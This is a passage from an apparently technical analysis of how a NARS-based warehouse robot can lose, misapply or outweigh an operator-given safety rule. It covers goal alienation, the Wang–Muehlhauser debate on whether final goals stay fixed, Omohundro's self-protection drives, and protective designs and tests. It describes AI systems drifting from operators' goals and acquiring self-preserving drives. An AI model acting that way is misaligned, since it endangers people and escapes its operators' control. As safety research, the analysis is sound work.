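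NARS pools the reasons for and against an event before it commits itself. Wang gives a good reason for this in *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his textbook, where he warns that it would be terrible if the system immediately acted on one goal and then found that it had ruined a more important one. But pooling the reasons also means that enough reasons in favor can outweigh a prohibition.

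For example, the operators enter the event "driving while a person is in the aisle" with a desire-value of frequency 0 and confidence 0.9, which amounts to nine units of evidence against it. The robot then concludes from three separate delivery orders that driving on would help. Each conclusion has a confidence of 0.8, or four units of evidence in favor. Now 12 of 21 units are in favor, so the frequency is 0.57 and the confidence 0.95. The expectation has risen from 0.05 to 0.57, so the robot would drive if its threshold were 0.55, even though the prohibition is still part of the evidence.

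Repairing a weakened rule takes more evidence than entering it did. Wang points out in *The self-organization of beliefs* that merging a belief with its negation can neutralize it, but also increases the total evidence, which makes later revisions harder. For example, after nine units of contrary evidence, the belief about harm has a frequency of 0.5. To bring the frequency back up to 0.9, the operators would need to add 72 units of positive evidence, eight times the original amount. A single input with a confidence of 0.986 would do this, but a second input at the default confidence would only raise the frequency to 0.67.

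### How a rule's meaning can drift

A rule can keep its wording and numbers and still come to cover different cases. In NARS, the meaning of a term consists of its relations to other terms, as the system has experienced them. When the system adds, revises or forgets relations, the term's meaning changes.

Suppose the robot's camera reports a "picker", a "driver" or a "visitor", but never a "person". The rule about persons then applies to these through beliefs such as "picker → person". If that belief and the rule both have the default truth-value, NARS can conclude in a single deduction that driving near a picker leads to harm, with an expectation of 0.905.

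Then the warehouse installs mechanical arms that pick goods from the shelves, and the camera labels them "picker" too. The robot correctly learns that many pickers aren't persons, and the frequency of "picker → person" falls to 0.6. The same deduction now gives a frequency of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.49, so the expectation is 0.55. The human pickers have lost most of their protection, although the rule hasn't changed. If the system forgot "picker → person", it could no longer apply the rule to them by this route.

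New relations can also widen a rule. If the robot came to believe that shop-window dummies are persons, it might refuse to enter an aisle that contained a few.

Preserving the rule's meaning would therefore require preserving at least some of the beliefs around *person*, *aisle*, *drive* and *harm*. Those beliefs contain further terms with their own relations, so there is no obvious place to stop. A check in the drive operation avoids this kind of drift because its meaning comes from the code and the sensor. However, if the camera's labels changed, the check would stay the same even when it needed to change with them.

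### Original and derived goals

NARS also constantly makes new goals. Wang distinguishes original goals, which somebody gives to the system, from derivative goals, which the system produces from existing goals and beliefs. A goal such as keeping people unharmed is too broad to achieve in one step, so the robot has to derive more specific goals. The goals it derives depend on which beliefs it happens to select at the time.

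Once NARS has derived a goal, it treats that goal independently of its parent goal. Wang calls this "functional autonomy", a term borrowed from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who used it in 1937 for human motives that outlive their original purpose. Remembering and consulting all the goals that each goal was derived from would take a lot of memory and time, and a derived goal may be useful for other purposes after its parent is gone.

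The link between a derived goal and the original goal can then become merely historical, which Wang calls "goal alienation". The warehouse robot might derive "keep the gate to aisle 4 shut" from "keep people unharmed" because it believes that a shut gate keeps people away from forklifts. The gate goal is useful every day and becomes strong. Then a fire breaks out and the people in aisle 4 need the gate open. The original goal may still be in memory, unchanged, while the gate goal puts people in danger.

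Wang uses this to argue against relying on "super goals" such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Even if a system derives all its other goals from a benign one, the consequences can be harmful, because the beliefs it uses in the derivation may be wrong. A system could restrict itself to goals it can prove consistent with the original ones, but Wang thinks it would then be no more intelligent than a conventional computer. He doesn't conclude that such systems must get out of control. Derived goals also depend on experience, so he wants people to control what the system experiences as well as which goals they give it.

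Pei Wang's conference paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) extends the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a whole. In its discussion section, reproduced in the forum post *Pei Wang: Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, he argues that an AGI should have many goals, some vague and some in conflict. It can't consider all of them in each decision or keep a complete record of how it derived them, and the derived goals aren't guaranteed to be consistent with the given ones. An engineer may therefore be unable to trace a dangerous action back to the original goal that led to it. Hahm, Xu and Wang mention that NARS does keep a limited record of a goal's origins.

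In the same section, Wang replies to Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AGI systems will tend to develop drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever goals they start with. Wang finds this likely, but adds that people have potentially dangerous goals too, and that the solution is to prevent such goals from becoming dominant rather than from forming. In NARS, that would depend on other goals, including any safety goals, remaining strong enough to compete.

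A reader of the forum post asked whether Wang considers inconsistent goals unavoidable or desirable. Wang's textbook suggests he believes both. He thinks limited knowledge makes goal alienation inevitable, and he also credits goal alienation with much that people value, such as art and games, which they now pursue for their own sake.

### Do final goals change too?

Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) debated these claims in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, an exchange of letters. Luke Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety. Wang argued that a carefully designed goal system alone cannot make an AGI safe. An AGI has to adapt, he said, so the goals it actively pursues will change with experience and are "not fully restricted by its initial (given) goals".

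Muehlhauser objected that this is only true of instrumental goals, which a system pursues for the sake of something else. Final goals are those it pursues for their own sake, and he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. If this is right, a safety rule entered as a final goal should be the last thing the system would give up. The robot might stop shutting gates, but it would still have the goal of keeping people unharmed and would protect that goal itself.

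Wang's distinction between original and derivative goals doesn't answer Bostrom's objection, because where a goal came from doesn't settle whether the system pursues it for its own sake. Wang had written in an earlier letter that the initial goals won't always dominate. He wrote only one letter after the objection, and in it he ended the exchange without responding to Bostrom's argument.

NARS has no separate place for final goals. An original goal enters memory with a budget and a desire-value like any other goal, and the system can revise, neglect or lose it through the same mechanisms. The desired state D isn't a final goal either, since it only summarizes the system's current goals. Hahm, Xu and Wang accept that over a very long life a NARS may no longer desire the goals its users first gave it, and note that users could enter those goals again from time to time.

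Bostrom's argument also requires an agent that can foresee a change in its goals and prevent it. A NARS that loses a goal through decay doesn't decide to lose it. To prevent this, it would have to notice the risk beforehand, derive a goal to preserve the first one, and give that goal enough processing time while tasks involving parcels compete for the same time. Wang and Hammer similarly argue in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* that decision theory and reinforcement learning assume more knowledge and resources than an AGI will have.

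This reply is convincing for NARS as it stands, but it doesn't establish Wang's broader claim about every adaptive system. A reasoner could keep a few given goals fixed, adapt all its other goals and beliefs, and still learn a great deal. Muehlhauser's distinction makes sense for such a system even though current versions of NARS don't implement it.

Wang's second argument holds even then. Fixed goals don't determine behavior, because behavior also depends on knowledge and resources. Muehlhauser agreed, but replied that the more a system has of both, the more confidently people can predict that it will achieve its final goals. A system under AIKR has too little of both, so people can predict this less confidently. The warehouse robot could permanently keep the goal of not harming anyone and still drive into the aisle, because it had revised its belief about driving or no longer counted a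 picker as a person.

*Metagoals Endowing* (2024) describes any serious AGI architecture as only a starting point for a system that will modify itself, including its goals and the processes that guide its self-modification. The paper proposes metagoals, goals about how the system should change, to reconcile stable goals with this self-modification. In a NARS, a metagoal stored as an ordinary goal would be as open to revision and forgetting as the safety rule it was supposed to preserve.

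## How a safety rule can be lost or left unused

Suppose that no evidence has weakened the warehouse rule and that its terms still mean what the operators intended. The robot may still fail to stop for a person in the aisle, for any of four reasons:

- **Deletion:** the rule is no longer in memory.
- **Delay:** the rule is in memory, but the program doesn't select it in time.
- **A broken chain:** the program selects the rule, but a belief that should connect it to the brakes is missing.
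- **Outweighing:** the rule gives the robot a reason to stop, but a delivery goal prevails.

All four look the same to a bystander.

### Deletion

OpenNARS removes the lowest-priority item from a full bag, and ONA removes the least useful concept, so an idle rule can disappear from either. The loss may be hard to notice. *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out that a forgotten belief can leave effects behind. For example, the robot may have used the rule to conclude that it should drive slowly in aisle 4, and used that conclusion every day since. After the rule disappears, the robot still slows down in aisle 4, but it drives at full speed in aisle 7, where it never drew such a conclusion. A tester who only tries aisle 4 would think the rule was intact.

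Asking the robot a question is a poor way to check whether it still has a rule. If no answer comes, the rule may be gone, or the program may not have reached it yet. The question is also a new task, which activates the concepts it mentions. An engineer who asks about people in aisles every morning may be keeping a rule in memory that would otherwise be forgotten. Looking up the rule's concept by name is safer because it doesn't depend on priority.

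### Delay

In the classic OpenNARS cycle, the program has to draw the right concept, then the right task and the right belief inside it. If the chances are 0.0045, 0.1 and 0.1, the program uses the rule with a chance of 0.000045 per cycle. The chance of using it at least once in n cycles is

1 − (1 − 0.000045)ⁿ

This gives about 4.4% for 1,000 cycles. Reaching 95% takes some 66,600 cycles, or about 11 minutes at 10 milliseconds per cycle.

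The calculation assumes that the chances stay constant, that the draws are independent, that only one concept leads to the rule and that using the rule once is enough. It is too pessimistic in some ways, because the program can reach a rule about people in aisles through *person* as well as *aisle*, and in the 3.1.0 design it may try a few beliefs on a selected task. But the last assumption is too optimistic, because braking usually takes more than one inference.

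The robot doesn't need the rule until a person appears, and seeing a person activates the concept *person*, which helps a lot. However, the 4.4% already includes this activation, because the 0.0045 chance in the earlier memory of 1,000 concepts is for a concept with priority 0.9.

Priority can't exceed 1, so the concept's share can grow much further only if it has less competition. With 100 concepts instead of 1,000, the share would be 0.045. Within the concept, the sighting is a new task with a high priority, so it might get half of the task draws instead of a tenth. It doesn't directly raise the priority of the old link to the rule, so the chance of selecting the belief stays at 0.1.

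| Situation | Within 100 cycles | Within 1,000 cycles | Cycles for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faded concept (priority 0.09), 1,000 concepts | 0.045% | 0.45% | 666,000 |
| Activated concept, 1,000 concepts | 0.45% | 4.4% | 66,600 |
| Activated concept, 100 concepts | 4.4% | 36% | 6,660 |
| The same, and the sighting gets half of the task draws | 20% | 89% | 1,330 |

Suppose the robot drives at 2 meters per second and needs 1 meter to stop, and a person steps out 3 meters ahead. The robot has one second to start braking, which is 100 cycles at 10 milliseconds per cycle. Even in the best case in the table, it has only a 20% chance of using the rule in that time.

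Faster hardware would help. Wang and colleagues expect an inference step to take on the order of milliseconds, and at 1 millisecond per cycle the robot would get 1,000 cycles in that second, raising its chance to 89%. But if the person stepped out only 1.1 meters ahead, the robot would have 50 cycles and an 11% chance.

OpenNARS isn't designed to guarantee more than this. Wang and colleagues define priority as relative urgency rather than a deadline, and they say a system under AIKR can't guarantee that it will meet every deadline.

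Activation doesn't help if the camera misses the person. It may also go to the wrong concept, since a report of a "picker" activates *picker*, and the program then needs another inference to get to *person*. If the program has evicted the concept that held the rule, *person* won't lead to it, no matter how active *person* becomes.

The 3.1.0 design does have some shortcuts. If a new judgment answers a question the robot is already working on, the judgment gains priority, and the program can use the belief tied to that question without drawing one. A robot that kept asking whether anyone was in the aisle would therefore react sooner, but each answer also lowers the question's priority. A new task can also set off work on a dormant task in the same concept, so the sight of a person might revive an old safety goal. Wang and colleagues offer this mechanism as an explanation of "inspiration".

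ONA should respond late less often than OpenNARS because it doesn't select items at random. A sighting enters its queue with priority 1, so ONA selects it almost immediately unless many other inputs arrive at the same time. At 10 milliseconds per step, Hammer and Lofthouse's toothbrush problem would take ONA at most 0.3 seconds and OpenNARS often about 17 minutes or more. The operators had supplied the relevant facts, so OpenNARS probably spent most of those steps combining them in unhelpful ways.

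Even a system that never forgets can be late to use a rule. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* describes simulated agents that delete nothing but can reason only with beliefs that are currently salient. If the reason for a proposal isn't salient, the agent can't evaluate it properly. However, agents with access to all their beliefs were more likely to rely on outdated ones when they had come across those more often than current ones.

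### A broken chain

To stop for a picker, the robot needs at least four items from its memory: that a picker is a person, that driving towards a person leads to injury, that injury is something to avoid, and that braking prevents it. If each item has a 95% chance of still being there, and the losses are independent, the robot has all four only 81% of the time. At 99% each, the figure is 96%. (The real figures may be somewhat better, because these items tend to be idle at the same times and so may disappear together.)

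The robot's behavior depends on which item is missing:

| Missing item | Likely behavior |
| --- | --- |
| A picker is a person | Stops for visitors but not for pickers |
| Driving towards a person leads to injury | Brakes, then may set off again while the person is still there |
| Injury is something to avoid | Predicts the injury and does nothing about it |
| Braking prevents injury | Has a reason not to drive, but may keep rolling |

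A test with a visitor would miss the first of these faults, and a test with a parked robot would miss the last.

ONA can lose the link to the brakes because, in Hammer's design, it drops the weakest predictors from each outcome's limited table. Suppose the operators enter the goal "no collision" and a sensor regularly reports "no collision". Almost everything the robot does is then followed by that outcome. The implication "if a shelf is ahead and the robot drives on, no collision follows" might have 999 confirmations and one failure, for an expectation of about 0.998. The implication about braking for a person, with nine confirmations and no failures, has an expectation of only 0.95. If the table has 20 places, 20 everyday implications like the one about shelves are enough to remove the one about braking, even though none of them, while accurate, helps the robot avoid a collision.

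### Outweighing

When goals conflict in NARS, the one with the higher desire-value wins, according to *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Safety goals get no special treatment. The decision rule described in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of notes from Temple University, turns a range of desire-values into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.55, a robot starts driving when its desire to drive rises from 0.54 to 0.56. A small drop in a prohibition's strength can therefore be enough to stop it from working.

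In ONA, another goal can override a safety goal without any comparison of their desire-values. Hammer's published algorithm works on one goal at a time and doesn't check how the chosen operation would affect other goals. When the program selects a delivery goal, it may drive because it rates driving as the best way to deliver the parcel.

The result then depends largely on which goal the program selects first. A new delivery order enters the queue with priority 1, while a safety goal given that morning has been decaying all day and may no longer be in the queue. Hammer's experiments can't show how often this matters, because each had one fixed objective. He writes that ONA can pursue several goals at once but leaves the demonstration to a later publication.

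The safety goal can support the wrong operation. Suppose a shelf and a person are both ahead, and both implications about "no collision" are still in the table. With a confidence of 0.9 for the goal and for each sighting, Hammer's formulas give a desire expectation of about 0.86 for braking and about 0.90 for driving on. ONA would therefore choose driving on as the way to avoid a collision. This is the paradox Xu found, and it arises here because driving past shelves has a longer record of success than braking for people.

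If no operation exceeds the threshold, ONA turns the preconditions of its implications into subgoals. One of those preconditions is "a person is ahead", because braking for a person leads to "no collision". Taken literally, the algorithm would give the robot a reason to find a person to brake for. Hammer's paper doesn't report anything like this, and a competing subgoal would often be stronger, but the derivation follows from the published pseudocode. Entering "collision" as an anti-goal would remove the reason to find people, if the program also checked the anti-goal before it acted on a delivery.

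### Why prohibitions are at a disadvantage

The published mechanisms seem to treat prohibitions worse than other goals. This is an inference from three rules in the sources, and no source makes the claim itself.

OpenNARS treats a prohibition that the robot is obeying as a solved task and cuts its priority. If the robot's goal is to have no person in front of it while driving, and it is 95% sure that this is so, the goal's priority drops from 0.9 to 0.045. A delivery goal that is only 5% achieved keeps a priority of 0.855. This is reasonable while the aisle is empty, but when somebody steps into it, the prohibition's achieving level falls, and the 3.1.0 design describes no step that restores the goal's priority. The goal has to wait for a duplicate to arrive or for the sighting to activate its concept.

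The system also rewards beliefs that it uses. In an example from *A General Theory of Intelligence*, it answers "Do swans fly?" by combining "Swans are birds" with "Birds fly", and both beliefs gain priority. A good safety rule often prevents the situation in which it would be rewarded. If the robot stays out of the aisles during shift changes, it meets fewer people, and its beliefs about what to do when it meets one go unused.

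Finally, the system gets less evidence from events that don't happen, which it detects mainly through failed anticipations. In Xu's example, such a negative observation has a confidence of only 0.5, and the first lesson the system draws from it ("pressing under the light leads to no hurt") has a confidence of 0.31, or 0.45 units of evidence. With an ordinary event observed at a confidence of 0.9, the same rule would have yielded 0.81 units. To reach the nine units behind a default belief, the system would need 20 successful preventions, compared with 12 ordinary successes.

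Xu cites a 2012 experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues that found a related pattern in people. Participants readily learned to act for a reward and to hold still to avoid a punishment, but they were slower to learn to act to avoid a punishment, which is what braking requires. Xu finds this consistent with his theory, in which active prevention takes extra steps, although he and the experimenters explain it by very different mechanisms.

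This disadvantage applies to any goal that is nearly always fulfilled without effort. Most prohibitions against rare accidents are like that, unlike most other goals. For example, "Keep the battery charged" is also fulfilled most of the time, but the battery runs down every few hours, so the robot regularly has to work on that goal and use the beliefs that serve it.

Near misses can remove a safety rule's disadvantage in retention if they rehearse the rule often enough. A person might appear every 50,000 cycles in a quiet warehouse and every 5,000 in a busy one. In the ONA memory described earlier, at one new concept per cycle, a concept used once lasts about 10,000 cycles. That is too short for the quiet warehouse, but in the busy one the first person arrives in time. If each appearance counts as a use, the concept can then last about 20,000 more cycles. After ten appearances it can last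 about 110,000, so the rule would survive even if the warehouse then became quiet.

It doesn't always preserve the rule's strength, since uneventful drives past people count against the belief that driving towards a person leads to injury. If each drive adds 0.45 units of negative evidence, 20 of them would reduce a default belief to a frequency of 0.5, and it would then rank low enough in ONA's table to be at risk of removal. A rule that braking keeps people unharmed would instead gain evidence from near misses in which the robot brakes and nobody gets hurt.

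### Evidence on loss under load

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a NARS loses a goal or belief when its memory runs short of space. The closest practical use that Hammer and Lofthouse mention is a traffic system in which OpenNARS identified jaywalking pedestrians in footage from many street cameras, using very little background knowledge. They don't report how often it missed a jaywalker, and steady traffic would keep that knowledge in use anyway.

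The nearest measurements come from Soar, a different architecture for intelligent agents. Li and Laird (2013), in *Preemptive Strategies for Overcoming the Forgetting of Goals*, had a simulated robot patrol a building, pick up objects and deliver them to other rooms. Soar, like NARS, treats waiting goals no differently from other items in memory. A goal's activation depends on how recently and how often the agent used it:

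activation = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here each t is the time since one use, and d is the decay rate. When the activation gets too low, the goal drops out of working memory, and the robot no longer recognizes the object it was supposed to pick up. Li and Laird describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem because the robot could retrieve the goal from long-term memory, but it would first have to realize that the goal applies.

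The robot rehearsed its goals either every 400 steps or whenever it entered a room. With 16 rehearsals each time, it completed these shares of its deliveries:

| Decay rate | Rehearsal every 400 steps | Rehearsal on entering a room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.38 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.42 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.46 | 4% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

The drop is much steeper than the change in decay suggests. For a single use 100 time units ago, raising the decay rate from 0.34 to 0.50 only about halves the sum inside the logarithm, from 0.21 to 0.10. But the result changes from complete success to complete failure, because goals either stay above the threshold or all eventually fall below it. ONA's eviction of the lowest-ranked concept could cause a similarly sudden drop. Loss of attention in an OpenNARS bag should be more gradual, since a faded item is still selected occasionally.

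Li and Laird also measured how many deliveries the agent could retrieve before it forgot the first one. Their fitted curve gives about 1,490 at a decay rate of 0.5 and about 38 at 0.9. When the robot rehearsed four times on entering each room, it completed 18% of its deliveries at the slowest speed and 53% at the fastest, because a slower robot has more time to forget between the doorway and the object. A NARS uses different formulas and thresholds, so these numbers don't apply to it.

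Some evidence also suggests that heavy forgetting can be harmless. *Forgetting and consolidation for incremental and cumulative knowledge acquisition systems* (2015) describes a system that learned how chess pieces move while keeping only 20 to 90 rules in its working space. When it exceeded the limit, it discarded up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the rules it rated least meaningful. The rules it settled on nearly always included those it had found without forgetting, and forgetting even helped it find rules that fully described how the king moves. A good criterion can therefore keep the important rules in a very small memory. But a chess rule is presumably supported by many examples, while the warehouse rule has to be kept without any.

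The retention test outlined for ONA could borrow from Li and Laird's design and separate the four failures. Researchers would first check that the robot stops for a person. After a quiet period with nothing but parcels, a person would appear while a delivery goal is active. In each run, the researchers would record:

1. whether the rule, its goal and the connecting beliefs are still in memory, by looking them up directly (deletion, or a broken chain if only a connecting belief is gone);
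2. how many cycles pass before the program first uses the rule (delay);
3. which of the expected conclusions it derives on the way to "brake" (other breaks in the chain);
4. which operation it carries out, and which goal led to it (outweighing).

The lookups should run on a saved copy of memory so that they don't refresh the rule. A second rule of the same form, which the robot uses every few hundred cycles, would show whether disuse or the load itself causes the failure. The researchers should vary the length of the quiet period, the rate of new concepts and the form of the rule, and include a condition with near misses. They would also have to vary the parcels from run to run, because a deterministic system given the same input would give the same result every time.

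If the robot never loses the rule in 300 independent runs of such a test, the researchers can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a loss. With a quiet period of 50,000 cycles at 10 milliseconds each, 300 runs take around 42 hours on one machine, so a small research group could do them in a weekend.

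## Ways to protect a safety rule from being forgotten

All four failures can happen without a fault in the code. To prevent them, the warehouse operators have to change how the robot stores its rule or put the rule somewhere else. They have seven main options, and the first three use only budget numbers that OpenNARS already has.

### The highest budget at input

An OpenNARS user can write a budget in front of a sentence. *InputOutputFormat*, a project page last updated in February 2010, defines the budget as a priority from 0 to 1 and a durability strictly between 0 and 1. The operators can therefore enter the warehouse rule with a priority of 1. In Wang and colleagues' 3.1.0 design, the system accepts a user's budget unchanged, although a later version might discount budgets from a channel that has delivered poor input before.

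Giving a rule a priority of 1 makes it slightly more likely to reach memory. In the busy text channel described earlier, a rule with the same priority as the 24 other tasks had a 34% chance of being drawn within its 10 cycles. If the rule has a priority of 1 and the others have 0.8, its chance rises to 40%.

Once the rule is in memory, the advantage of a higher priority soon disappears. Suppose a bag's priorities add up to 200, the system makes one draw per 10-millisecond cycle, and the forgetting settings are the same as before (H = 10, r = 0.3 and a quality of 0.8). A judgment with the default priority of 0.8 and durability of 0.5 then falls to its priority floor in about 44 seconds. If the operators set its priority to 1 instead, it takes about 50 seconds, only six seconds longer.

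In ONA the operators gain nothing, because every input event starts with a priority of 1 anyway.

### Durability near 1

A higher durability slows the decay itself. In the same bag, a goal with a priority of 0.9 takes this long to reach its floor:

| Durability | Accesses | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 65 | 4.5 minutes |
| 0.99 | 660 | 44 minutes |
| 0.999 | 6,600 | 7.3 hours |

Each additional nine multiplies the time by ten, so 0.99999 would last about a month. Only a durability of exactly 1 would stop decay, and the input format excludes that value. The Java code may not enforce this limit everywhere. *Class BudgetValue* lists a method that sets durability to a given number and mentions no upper bound, so an engineer working inside the program might be able to set it to 1. Confirming this would require checking the source code.

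Durability protects only against decay. It does not affect the cut in priority that follows a solution, and a prohibition counts as solved whenever the robot obeys it. In the earlier example, priority would still drop from 0.9 to 0.045 at a durability of 0.999. This is a serious weakness for a prohibition, because the cut will usually come long before slow decay would have mattered.

Goals that the robot derives from a durable goal are also much less durable. A goal with durability 0.99 and a belief with durability 0.5 produce a subgoal with durability 0.495 at most. The concept that holds the rule doesn't stay durable either, since each incoming link moves the concept's durability towards the link's own. If the updating rate is 0.1, ten links with durability 0.5 lower a concept's durability from 0.99 to 0.67.

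In ONA, durability is a global setting. Raising it keeps both the safety goal and every parcel event in the queue longer, without changing their order. The forgetting cycles in *Class Parameters* have a similar drawback, because they apply to a whole type of bag.

### High quality

Quality seems the natural place to record that a rule matters, because it sets the floor below which decay can't push an item's priority, but the 2010 input format has no field for it. Rust Digger's *common narsese*, which documents a later Narsese dialect, allows a budget of three numbers. The third is quality, though a NARS that reads it may still recalculate it. In the older Java version, *Class BudgetFunctions* derives a judgment's quality from its truth-value.

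Even the maximum quality of 1 gives a floor of only 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the setting. In the bag above, an item at 0.3 waits 667 draws on average. Every concept named by a single word also starts with a quality of 1, so the rule's concept would have the same floor as *parcel* and *shelf*.

A high floor should still help protect a concept from eviction, because a robot's memory probably holds many more long statements than single words, and the statements have lower floors. But OpenNARS forgets lazily, lowering an item's priority only after using it. A parcel concept that the program has never drawn therefore keeps its starting priority, perhaps 0.8, while an often-used safety concept sits at its floor of 0.3. If the bag is full of unused parcel concepts, the program evicts the safety concept first. This follows from the published rules and is most likely in a very large memory, where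 the program draws each concept so rarely that most never decay.

A concept's quality may also drift after an engineer sets it by hand. Wang and colleagues suggest updating it with the sharpness of the concept's beliefs. After four units of contrary evidence, the belief that driving near a person leads to harm has a sharpness of 0.36. Ten updates at a rate of 0.1 would lower the concept's quality from 1 to 0.58, so a rule that has lost some support would also be less protected.

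### A flag against eviction

A more direct method is to mark an item as permanent. When a bag is full, the program would remove the lowest-priority unmarked item. This would be a small change to bags in the 3.1.0 design, because Wang and colleagues describe eviction as the only place where the system manages space while it runs.

OpenNARS seems to have no flag for marking an item as permanent. *Class BudgetValue* lists priority, durability and quality but no field for permanence, and *Class Parameters* has no setting for permanent items. The 3.1.0 design creates concepts at startup for the mental operations, the measures of satisfaction and well-being, and the term SELF, but it then treats them like concepts acquired from experience, with no exemption from forgetting.

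ONA may have a version of the flag. Its release notes for version 0.8.2 mention a mark for statements "not to be forgotten" but don't describe how it works, so an engineer would have to read the source code to learn whether it protects the concept, the belief or both. Under the 2020 usefulness formula, an engineer could instead give the concept a large artificial use count. With 10,000 places and one new concept per cycle, a concept with a million recorded uses would last about 10 billion cycles without use, or a little over three years at 10 milliseconds per cycle.

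The flag must cover every place where the rule can drop out. In OpenNARS, these are the concept named after the rule, the term-links that lead to it from *person* and *aisle*, and the belief's entry in its table. In ONA, they include the implication's place in the table of its outcome. If a flagged link merges with an ordinary duplicate, the result must keep the flag. The program must also reserve a flagged item's place in the bag while the item is out for processing.

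The truth-value and desire-value of an item flagged against eviction can still change, so the robot can keep the rule forever and yet learn that driving past people is usually harmless.

### Keeping a rule and consulting it

The flag also leaves the rule's priority unchanged. A faded concept with a priority of 0.09 in a memory of 1,000 concepts gave the robot a 0.045% chance of using its rule within 100 cycles, and the flag doesn't raise that chance. The robot could still hit somebody because it failed to use a rule that was in its memory.

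The robot can apply a safety rule and still not act on the conclusion because the conclusion's priority is too low. *Class Parameters* lists two thresholds for carrying out an operation, one for how desirable it is and one for its priority. A derived braking goal might be desirable enough but have too low a priority, since each derivation multiplies priorities below 1 and so produces a lower one. The page doesn't give the values of the thresholds.

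When ONA makes decisions, keeping a rule in memory comes closer to ensuring that the rule is consulted. Hammer and Lofthouse's program can use an idle implication as easily as a recent one, so a permanent implication about braking would be available whenever the safety goal came up. To act on the implication, the program also needs a recent event that matches its precondition, such as the sighting of a person, and somebody has to make sure the goal comes up.

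Pinning the rule also preserves its flaws. Xu argues that the desire-value functions may not be well justified, especially in OpenNARS and ONA. Pinning the goal "no injury" may make Xu's paradox permanent. To avoid this, the operators would need to pin an anti-goal, which the published versions of OpenNARS and ONA don't have.

### The beliefs that a rule needs

Protecting the rule alone does little if the robot forgets that pickers are persons. The set of items to protect grows quickly, even in a simple warehouse with one aisle:

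| Purpose | Items to keep | Number | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule itself | Injury is to be avoided, driving towards a person leads to it, braking prevents it | 3 | 3 |
| Recognizing people | Pickers, drivers, visitors, cleaners and technicians are persons | 5 | 8 |
| Recognizing the place | Each of 12 camera zones is part of the aisle | 12 | 20 |
| Recognizing the action | Going forward, reversing and turning are kinds of driving | 3 | 23 |

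Encoding one English sentence took 22 beliefs and an anti-goal. In the 3.1.0 design, each belief has its own concept, and the words in the table need another 25 concepts. Each belief also needs at least two term-links so that the program can reach it from its terms. In total, 47 concepts and at least 44 links need protection.

Complicated wording further increases the number of concepts that need protection. An inference rule in OpenNARS works only one or two levels deep in a statement. Wang and colleagues give the example of a statement nested inside two others, which the program can't reach directly from its innermost terms. If the operators put *person* that deep inside a safety rule with several conditions, the concept *person* won't have a link to the safety rule. The program would have to go through an intermediate concept, which would then need protection too.

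Later rules require fewer new beliefs if they overlap with the first. A rule about people on ladders could reuse everything in the table and might add only one belief about the danger and two about what counts as a ladder. A rule about chemical spills would reuse much less of the table.

The set also changes after deployment. When a camera update introduces the label "contractor", the robot needs a new protected belief that contractors are persons, and somebody has to notice this. The program could instead flag every belief it combines with a flagged rule. But the robot often meets people while carrying parcels, so the flag would gradually spread to beliefs about parcels.

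### A reserved store with its own cycles

A separate store for safety rules could address both deletion and delay. Ordinary items couldn't evict anything from it, and the program would have to process its rules regularly. OpenNARS 3.1.0 goes through its channels, buffers and memory in turn, and an engineer could add the store to that sequence. The new code would have to guarantee the store a minimum number of steps, since the program can otherwise skip a component whose tasks have low priority.

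Suppose there are six other units and each takes its maximum of three steps per visit. If the safety store always gets one step per visit, it gets at least one in every 19 cycles, and so at least five in the 100 cycles the robot has to start braking. That is enough for one rule if getting from "a picker is ahead" to "brake" takes four inference steps and the program always picks the right premises. If the store gets three steps per visit, a full round takes at most 21 cycles and the store gets at least 12 steps in 100 cycles, enough for three rules. This guarantee is better than the 20% chance calculated for the ordinary bag in the best case, but it holds only for a few rules at a time and only if the sighting reaches the store at once.

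The whole chain of inference has to take place in the store. If the first conclusion, "a person is ahead", goes into ordinary memory like any other derived task, it will compete with the parcels there. The supporting beliefs must therefore be in the store too.

ONA has a mechanism that looks similar. According to OpenNARS's release notes, version 0.9.1 divides goals into layers by derivation depth. This reserves attention for subgoals, but a safety goal and a delivery order both arrive as input, so they probably compete in the same layer. MeTTa-NARS stores goals separately, but the safety goal and the delivery order share that store too.

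A reserved store doesn't settle conflicts between goals. The system may retrieve the braking goal on time and still not brake, because its desire to drive is stronger.

### Entering the rule again

Operators can also enter the rule repeatedly, which requires no change to OpenNARS or ONA. In the 2010 input format, a line containing only a whole number sets how many inference steps pass before the next task. A file could therefore alternate the rule with the number 5,000 to re-enter it every 5,000 steps.

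This interval would be short enough for ONA's concept memory in the earlier example, where a concept used once lasted about 10,000 cycles. Each repetition should also count as a use and so extend the concept's life. A safety goal needs much more frequent reminders, because it leaves the queue within 460 cycles if events keep 99% of their priority per cycle.

Frequent reminders can also reduce delay. Each new goal enters ONA with a priority of 1, and the program checks whether an implication and a recent event support an operation for it. If the operators send the goal every 50 cycles, the program should make this check within half a second of the sighting, which leaves the other half second for braking. This is probably the most practical design for ONA today among those that work inside memory. It still requires that the braking implication stay in its table, and that the goal be worded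 so that driving past shelves doesn't look like the best way to prevent a collision.

Repeating a rule helps less predictably in OpenNARS. A repeated item merges with the old one and gains priority and durability, so three entries with a durability of 0.9 merge into one with 0.999. But the system also lowers the priority of a judgment whose content it already knows, which may cancel part of the benefit. A reminder can also expire in a busy buffer. If each reminder has a 34% chance of getting through, there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten will.

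Repetition also adds evidence for the belief. ONA gives each new input its own identifier, so it counts ten copies of a belief as ten independent observations. This can offset the effect of uneventful drives. If the robot gathers four units of contrary evidence between two reminders worth nine units each, the frequency of the belief settles at about 0.69 instead of falling towards 0. With two reminders in the same period, it settles at 0.82. However, repetition also makes the belief hard to correct. After 100 reminders, it rests on 900 units of evidence, all from one decision by the operators.

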